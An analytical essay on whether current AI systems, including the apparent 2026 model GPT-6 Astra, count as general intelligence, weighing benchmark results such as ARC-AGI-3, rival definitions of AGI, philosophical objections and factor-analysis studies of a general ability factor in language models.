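# Have Current AI Systems Reached General Intelligence? Translation, Scientific Work and Social Interaction as Tests

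## What general intelligence is supposed to be able to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly human competence across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks, such as a program that can only play chess. People who use the term AGI disagree about which tasks count, which humans set the standard, and whether a system has to equal those humans or beat them. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Descriptions of AGI often include the ability to translate as well as a person, do science, and deal with people.

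OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to another outlet quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

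Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of AI hype, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in his newsletter, which gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that by several reports Astra was a genuine advance. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the test result that OpenAI's supporters cited most, also declined to call the model an AGI.

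Astra is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and reason. An LLM works as an agent when it uses tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, in repeated steps towards a goal. Brockman emphasized Astra's abilities as an agent, which include operating a user's computer directly, filling in forms and going through spreadsheets.

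### One model, two scores

The most widely repeated figure came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its tasks are two-dimensional, turn-based puzzle games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then win in few moves. The number of moves matters because the ARC Prize foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

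The difference was the harness, the software around a model in a test that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do between steps. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier steps and condenses the record when it grows too long (called compaction). OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how that harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing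 about a sixth as much output.

A good deal of Astra's rise from 62.7% under the Standard harness to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter seems to come from how the software handles memory, not from anything peculiar to Astra. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% under the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The Standard figures are the ones to use for comparing models, and there Astra still leads Sol by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%. (Many outlets, including TNW, first compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses.) It is less clear which harness to use for comparing a model with people. Human players don't forget their reasoning after each move, which favors the adapter, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI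 should also manage under the Standard harness's minimal conditions.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the general public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is harder to beat than the average player because it excludes players who didn't finish the level. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

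That result is impressive, but it does not support the claim that Brockman and Huang based on it. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the benchmark's games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the world. In the Information Age article *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out much else. He would expect to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. These concerns are about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that nobody can judge whether AGI has been reached without a stable definition of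 it.

### Four definitions and where they put the bar

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because a system has to beat people across most of what the economy pays for. Tests of office work are much more relevant to it than puzzle games, but the launch evidence from such tests was thin. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own economic-work benchmarks was missing from the results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra fell well below its predecessor's ranking when the independent firm Artificial Analysis tested it on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's September claim that the AGI era has arrived therefore looks weak by the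 company's own definition.

Johnson objects to the definition, arguing that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that care or ethical judgement can matter a great deal but earn little. OpenAI itself seems less attached to the concept of AGI than it was. Sam Altman, its chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that emphasise AGI less than the Charter did.

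*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaces a single threshold for general intelligence with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so for English writing only adults who are literate and fluent in English count. To hold a level as a general system rather than a narrow one, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions, and they place the Charter's threshold much higher,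 at Exceptional. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging.

They did not build the test that would decide such ratings or settle which tasks belong in it. In one place they write that failing at a single kind of task that people can typically do is enough to deny a system a level. In another they suggest that the share of tasks a system must pass is very high but probably below 100%. Walsh's eight-year-old is a case on which these two standards differ.

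In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They score systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. The abilities are drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. A system that scores 100% is an AGI; GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. They measure what educated people commonly have, and deliberately leave out specialist know-how and any prediction about jobs. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and behave like someone with amnesia.

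*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, lists ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. In the paper's three-stage protocol, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people under the same conditions and with the same tools, and then plot where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty.

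The tasks should be held out, or kept private, to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the ability. For the human comparison, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They set no threshold for AGI. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly anyone in it. A system that lags behind people on even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for weakness in memory, as it could if the scores were summed.

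Translation, science and social ability have very different places in these schemes.

| Definition | Translation | Science | Social ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Not named; counts as paid work | Not named; counts as paid work | Not named; counts where a job needs it |
| Morris and colleagues | Only as an example of a tool: an app that reads a sign | An example of what people might use expert-level AI for; not on the list of abilities to test | Interpersonal intelligence and theory of mind are on the list of abilities to test |
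| Hendrycks and colleagues | Absent; the sample questions are specific to English | 2%, for knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology; no research | 2% for theory of mind; empathy and reading faces come under other abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Absent; mastery of one language is enough | "Knowledge discovery", one of five kinds of problem solving | One of the ten faculties |

(Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, and to predict their actions from it.)

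None of the definitions discussed here requires translation. Burnell and colleagues explain in a footnote that the number of languages a system knows depends on what it has in memory, while picking up a new one is a matter of learning. This seems right, since a person who speaks only one language is not less of a general intelligence. Research is similar. Most well-educated adults have never discovered anything, so a system that fails to do so performs no worse than they do, and a system that beats the median secondary-school graduate at forming hypotheses may still be useless in a laboratory. Dealing with people is different because nearly every adult does it daily, so a clear failure there would count heavily against a claim of AGI. Success at translation or science can only count in favour, and how much it counts depends on whether a system could succeed without being general.

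### Tasks that only a general intelligence could do

Researchers informally call a task AI-complete if they think only a system with general intelligence could solve it. The name is modeled on "NP-complete" in computer science, where a fast method for one problem in the class would yield a fast method for all the others. Unrestricted translation was a common example. A translator has to know what a text is about, what its writer meant and what its reader will understand, so it seemed that a machine would need general intelligence before it could translate.

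People tend to stop thinking a task requires general intelligence once a machine does it. One reason is that people need broad understanding to do the task and infer that any system would, until somebody builds a machine that does it another way. Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as exceptional but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but also narrow. The other reason is that machines usually solve only part of the task. A system that translates a thousand news sentences well may still be unable to translate a contract or a joke, and the original argument was about translating every kind of text.

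Those who think AGI has arrived are more suspicious of these changes in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call the term a constantly moving goalpost. Forrester accuses Marcus in particular of helping to develop their definition and then shifting to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. The charge has some merit, though the change would matter only if a system met the older definition. The charge does not fit ARC Prize. Its researchers admit they were wrong to expect that the number of actions needed would continue to separate people from machines, but they had said in advance that a perfect score would not show that a system was an AGI. Morris and colleagues had made a similar point about five tasks that Marcus proposed earlier, which included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written proofs into symbolic form.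 They wrote that failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear that passing them all would show that it is.

### What to ask of a result

If no single task settles the matter, the weight of a result depends on its details, and four questions bring out most of them.

The meaning of "human level" depends on which humans a system is compared with, such as bilingual students or professional translators, passers-by or specialists in the field. The definitions above differ on this more than on anything else, and a system can be ahead of one group and well behind the other at the same time.

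Private test sets help ensure that a system has not seen the test items in training. Where there is none, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or asking similar but distinct ones, to see whether the score drops. Tests other than exams can have the same problem. A novel and its published translation may both be in the training data, and the solution to an "open" problem may be in an old paper that nobody remembered.

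A result also depends on how much people or the harness supplied. Someone may have chosen the problem, broken it into steps, or picked the one good answer out of fifty. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent with a calculator in hand. In another ARC-AGI-3 set-up, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze, combat and patrol solvers for a single game. ARC Prize counts that as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter. Unlike a person with a calculator, however, Astra wrote the solvers itself.

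The last question is how reliable the performance was. Language models can give very different answers to the same question on repeated runs, so a best score is a poor guide to what a user will get. Astra's launch shows how loosely companies can report reliability. OpenAI put the model's rate of hallucination (confident invention) at 4.2% on an internal test, while Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own knowledge benchmark. The tests differ, so the figures do not contradict each other, but neither is a general measure of how often Astra makes things up. According to TNW, OpenAI's figure changed to 2% on the launch page and later went back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers looked for the method in the model's documentation and found that it does not even give the number of test items, so an outsider cannot work out how much of that difference might be noise.

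## The argument that AGI is already here

Jensen Huang gave no argument when he announced that AGI had arrived, but four academics at the University of California San Diego had published one seven months earlier. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. *Nature* had invited the piece as a comment, an opinion article rather than a peer-reviewed research paper. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin studies the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. They wrote about the models of early 2026, so their case doesn't rest on Astra or its puzzle scores.

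They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then explain this in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within each. They use clear cases to show how much is enough. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic, and any exact line between the two would be arbitrary. The argument then runs roughly like this:

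1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every domain, a humanlike mind or superintelligence (abilities beyond those of any human).
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads first.
4. What current LLMs say and do supports the same inference.

It follows that current LLMs have general intelligence too.

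Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does. They think Alan Turing would have made the same assumption in 1950, when he proposed judging machines by their conversation. Kenny Easwaran doubts this in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and Easwaran points out that it hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

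The list of things that general intelligence doesn't require is more important. Chen told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence and expect an AGI to know everything, which no individual human does. Chen and colleagues also think learning speed is irrelevant, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. ARC Prize would disagree, since it defines AGI partly by how efficiently a system learns. The chess example works for skills someone already has, but a general intelligence also has to learn new ones, and a person who needed ten years to learn each new game would be at a serious disadvantage.

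### Inferring intelligence from behavior

Philosophers call the reasoning in the third premise inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) traces it to Charles Peirce, who described the closely related idea of reasoning from an effect back to a supposed cause, and to Gilbert Harman, who popularized inference to the best explanation in 1965. The rule is to infer a hypothesis if, were it true, it would explain the evidence better than its competitors.

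Suppose a new mechanic fixes an unfamiliar engine, explains why the repair works and correctly predicts what would happen if one part were missing. The repair could have been luck, and the mechanic could have memorized the explanation from a manual. But understanding engines would account for all three, so we infer that the mechanic understands them. This conclusion isn't certain, and we would withdraw it if we found that a friend was giving the mechanic instructions through an earpiece.

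*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model's failure at a task shows that it lacks an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For example, LLMs have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they process text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter. The failure is therefore weak evidence that they can't count.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for LLMs into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In an experiment in San Diego in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that the leading LLMs meet the first two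 tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since few humans meet it.

They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this. That is true, but we can do so because we already know a lot about people. Somebody who can hold a conversation can almost always remember last week, learn a new job and find the way out of an unfamiliar building. We cannot infer such abilities from a model's gold medal in mathematics unless abilities go together in models as they do in people.

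### Five objections and the replies

Chen and colleagues answer a long list of objections, and five of them matter most for translation, science and dealing with people.

Critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots" because they think the models only recombine patterns from their training text, and so must fail at truly new problems. If this were right, LLMs could not do original science. Alfredo Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, summarizes the evidence against this view, though he rejects the conclusion: LLMs solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and carry skills from one field to a distant one. In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter argued that LLMs can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate, but conceded that most human work,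 including in science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply to networks with so many dimensions, because almost any new input counts as extrapolation. This seems right, and it is more useful to ask whether the solution to a particular problem had already been published.

The objection that matters most for translation is that LLMs know only words and have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can correctly answer "what if" questions. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but correctly answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The rule book could cover "what if" questions, and Searle would still say that the man doesn't understand Chinese.

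Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, gives a more practical example. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or policy reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. LLMs learn from the opinions, so they decide cases more like law students than like judges. One commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and another that developers could train models on more than published opinions. The first reply is a fair defense of the models' intelligence, but it wouldn't help a translator who has to work out what a client left unsaid.

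Chen and colleagues say that hallucination is becoming less common, and that humans also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that LLMs make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter there adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge ends, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable.

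Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, describes a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when they were told that the evidence was uncertain. Human error shows that a system can make mistakes and still be intelligent, but not that errors by people and models are equally easy to catch, which matters a great deal in translation and research.

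The objection about agency is that LLMs don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, at Daily Nous, considers this argument much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. A commenter at Leiter Reports argues similarly that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so deciding what is worth doing is part of the competence. Another commenter replies that companies may choose to sell predictable models, and that researchers have already built agents that develop their own goals. The oracle comparison works well for translation, where the client supplies the text, but less well for science, where choosing the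 problem is often the hard part.

Some critics also say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require human abilities that involve movement. Conner adds that Hawking did have a body, and that bodies matter because they let a system act and learn from the results. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* extends this to social life, arguing that infants learn through touch, imitation and shared attention, and that language models lack this grounding. It does seem possible to reason well without a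 body, but that doesn't show how well a system without one would run a laboratory or get on with people.

### Intelligence or imitation

In the abstract for *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk at UC San Diego Extended Studies, Chen attributes experts' resistance partly to conceptual confusion, partly to emotion and partly to commerce. However, some critics have objections that can't be dismissed on any of these grounds.

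The philosopher Edward Feser thinks the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, he says that "cognitive tasks" often just means tasks that require intelligence, which would make the definition circular. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. He sees mathematics, language and science as results of intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

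The circularity is fairly easy to fix, since Chen and colleagues could replace "cognitive tasks" with a list of abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. The concern about imitation is more serious. Feser compares LLMs to stage magicians. However good the show, we know it isn't real magic because we know the kind of methods magicians use. Likewise, he argues, algorithms respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so we already know that an LLM only simulates intelligence. He therefore denies that we need to ask which explanation is best.

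A reader commented under the article that Feser begs the question too, because he gives no meaningful way to tell real intelligence from a very sophisticated simulation. The analogy also works only if we know in advance that the method can't produce the real thing. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings, yet people understand things. So Feser needs a further reason to think computation can't produce understanding.

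*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects more to the question than to the argument. Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people often use interchangeably with superintelligence and associate with robots like C-3PO. They distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but the associations remain. The post describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in their title may be yes in one sense and no in another. This seems to me a fair warning about the title, but it leaves the argument about general intelligence mostly intact.

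### Does the same inference apply to machines?

Most of the critics accept that people have general intelligence and that we recognize it from their behavior. They mainly dispute the fourth premise, that the behavior of LLMs supports the same inference.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, gives the best argument against inferring intelligence from behavior in the Daily Nous discussion. In principle, a large enough look-up table could store a good answer to anything somebody might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So behavior alone can't settle whether something is intelligent. More importantly, an inference to the best explanation has to take account of all the evidence, including where the behavior came from. We can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but we would look more carefully if we knew many people were making convincing fakes.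 Large teams of engineers built LLMs, which didn't grow up or go to school. Maudlin concludes that the same words are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from an LLM than when they come from a person.

Vannacci (2026) makes a stronger claim in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we have no explanation other than intelligence for people's cognitive behavior, but we do have one for LLMs, because we know that they work by statistical optimization of token prediction. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. The essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies that AGI is possible even in principle, arguing that mathematics can't adequately model the systems one would need to build it.

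That standard seems too high. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behavior in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing what developers trained a model to do also doesn't tell us how the trained model does it. Bergen told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, similarly argue that critics who point to the simple training objective misunderstand optimization.

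Maudlin's argument still holds after these replies, but how much it matters depends on the task. When a model answers a published exam question, memorization is a serious possible explanation, but a private test can largely rule it out. Imitation is harder to rule out in conversation, because developers train LLMs on human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. A new proof is therefore better evidence of intelligence than a charming conversation, even though far more people can hold a conversation than prove a theorem.

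Marcus and his co-authors also dispute how well LLMs perform. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies train models to do well on them, and that performance falls when conditions change even modestly. They cite economic studies, including a 2025 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. These points need checking against newer models, because the reply predates Astra and several of the studies date from 2023 to 2025.

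### Superhuman at some things, worse than most people at others

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd says he thinks we don't have AGI yet, but he doesn't rely on any claim about real understanding. He grants that LLMs are superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he thinks they are still worse than almost all humans at other things, including managing a project that takes more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. They couldn't even match children at Pokémon. Todd was writing when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, so some of his list is probably out of date.

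Some people answer that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs a better harness. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the harness yet, we don't have AGI. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much under a different harness that it gives some support to the view that the intelligence is already there. But the ARC-AGI-3 tasks are short games, and it is unclear how much a better harness would help a system do a month of work or deal with a dishonest customer.

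Part of the disagreement is about the human baseline. Chen and colleagues compare an LLM with an individual person, who can't do most jobs, whereas Todd compares it with people skilled at each task, because those are the people we hire. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can publicly settle whether AGI has arrived until the definition, comparison group, tasks and rule for passing are fixed. A lower baseline wouldn't remove all of Todd's examples, though, since almost everybody can do several of them.

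David Duffy offers a possible defense of LLMs at Daily Nous. He compares them to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and notes that such people can still be generally intelligent. The comparison works for one or two missing abilities but gets less convincing as the list grows to include memory, navigation, long projects and spotting a swindler.

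## Whether success at one ability predicts success at others

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. For example, people with large vocabularies are usually better than average at remembering things and solving spatial puzzles. So a good result in mathematics raises our expectations of a person's other abilities. Whether a model's result should do the same depends on whether models show this pattern too, and on what causes it.

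Psychologists measure the pattern with correlations. A correlation of 0 means that a score on one test doesn't help predict the score on another, and a correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests taken by people at about 0.45 to 0.50. One score is therefore a useful but rough predictor of another, and many people are good at one thing and poor at another.

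### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g* (general intelligence), explains these correlations. Factor analysis tests how well one or more unobserved quantities could reproduce a set of correlations.

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with memory, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with memory. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The square of vocabulary's loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory. A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (the spread in people's scores) that *g* accounts for. This is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for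 arithmetic and 36% for memory, or about 50% on average. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as typical for people.

A single factor, *g*, can be made to fit almost any three tests, so a fourth is needed to check it. If a puzzle test correlates 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading on *g* must be 0.5, and it should correlate 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with memory. If it instead correlates 0.70 with arithmetic, those two tests share something besides *g*, and the analyst needs a second factor.

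None of this shows what *g* is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical regularity, which is well established, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Other psychologists think that abilities help each other develop. You can ignore this dispute when predicting how a person will do on the next test, but it matters for machines, because a correlation found in people tells us about models only if its cause is also present in models.

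### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac examined whether AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than those for people.

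Part of the difference comes from the tests, which were longer and more reliable than those given to humans and didn't cover spatial ability. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure whether the models had intelligence or only something like what people gain from studying.

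A strong general factor means that a model which beats others at mathematics will probably beat them at history too. It doesn't measure how good the models are, and it could be very strong even if all of them were weak. The models averaged 18% on one set of school arithmetic problems, and half of them were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or fewer.

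Krakauer used fewer but better-known models: 39 of them, released between 2019 and 2025, with scores on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, partly because the newer benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out, and partly because companies often stop reporting the older ones. For his main analysis he used the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variance. (He used principal component analysis, which also counts variation peculiar to each test and so gives higher figures. In the three-test example above it would give 66% instead of 50%, so his 90% isn't directly comparable with the 66% of Ilić and Gignac.)

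Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone would make their scores on different benchmarks correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. The component still explained 77% of the variance.

He also argues that the factor is weakening. It explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers specialising in code, long reasoning or tool use, but each figure is based on seven models. For later models he reports 64%, but from a shorter set of four benchmarks and only four models, too few models for the check against randomly shuffled scores that he ran on the other groups. In the groups he could check, no second factor was distinguishable from chance. The rise and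 fall his title describes is therefore plausible but far from established.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. However, the method itself produces an average close to this. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, what remains after removing it has to sum to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation towards −0.25. The groupings that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics stayed grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding.

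### Ability or size?

Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Language models could show a general factor for a similar reason. Developers train larger models on more text, and more text contains more history, more arithmetic and more code. The scores would then rise together even if the skills were unrelated inside the model. Developers also try to improve scores on all the well-known benchmarks at once, and many models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

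Kearns (2025) tests this explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. For mathematics tests to have construct validity, they should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with a history test (discriminant validity). If all tests correlate equally, we have no reason to think the mathematics tests measure mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

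Ilić and Gignac's data show poor discriminant validity, meaning that their tests don't clearly separate one ability from another. They classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, as a reasoning test, but it correlated 0.95 with a reading test and only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. Their planned model, with four separate abilities under the general factor, didn't produce a usable solution.

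Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis treats each score as the result of hidden abilities plus error. Kearns added the number of parameters as an influence on those abilities. The dominant factor, which seems to have reflected model size, then disappeared, and the statistical model fitted the data better even after allowing for its complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method of estimating capabilities that ignores measurement error.

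The general factor could still be real. Larger networks might be more generally able, in which case size would cause general ability rather than compete with it as an explanation. Kearns's model can't be used to test this because it doesn't identify causes. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated 0.54 with the general factor, which leaves most of the variation in that factor unexplained. But the number of parameters is an imperfect measure of scale, because models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text.

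The correlations hold for the kinds of test the analyses used, almost all of which were short written questions with a known answer. BIG-Bench Hard has a task on spotting translation errors, but Kearns left it out because the leaderboard did not report it for every model. None of the three analyses included translating a text, running an experiment or dealing with a person over time. A high score in mathematics is a fair reason to expect a high score on written science questions, but a much weaker reason to expect success at any of those three tasks.

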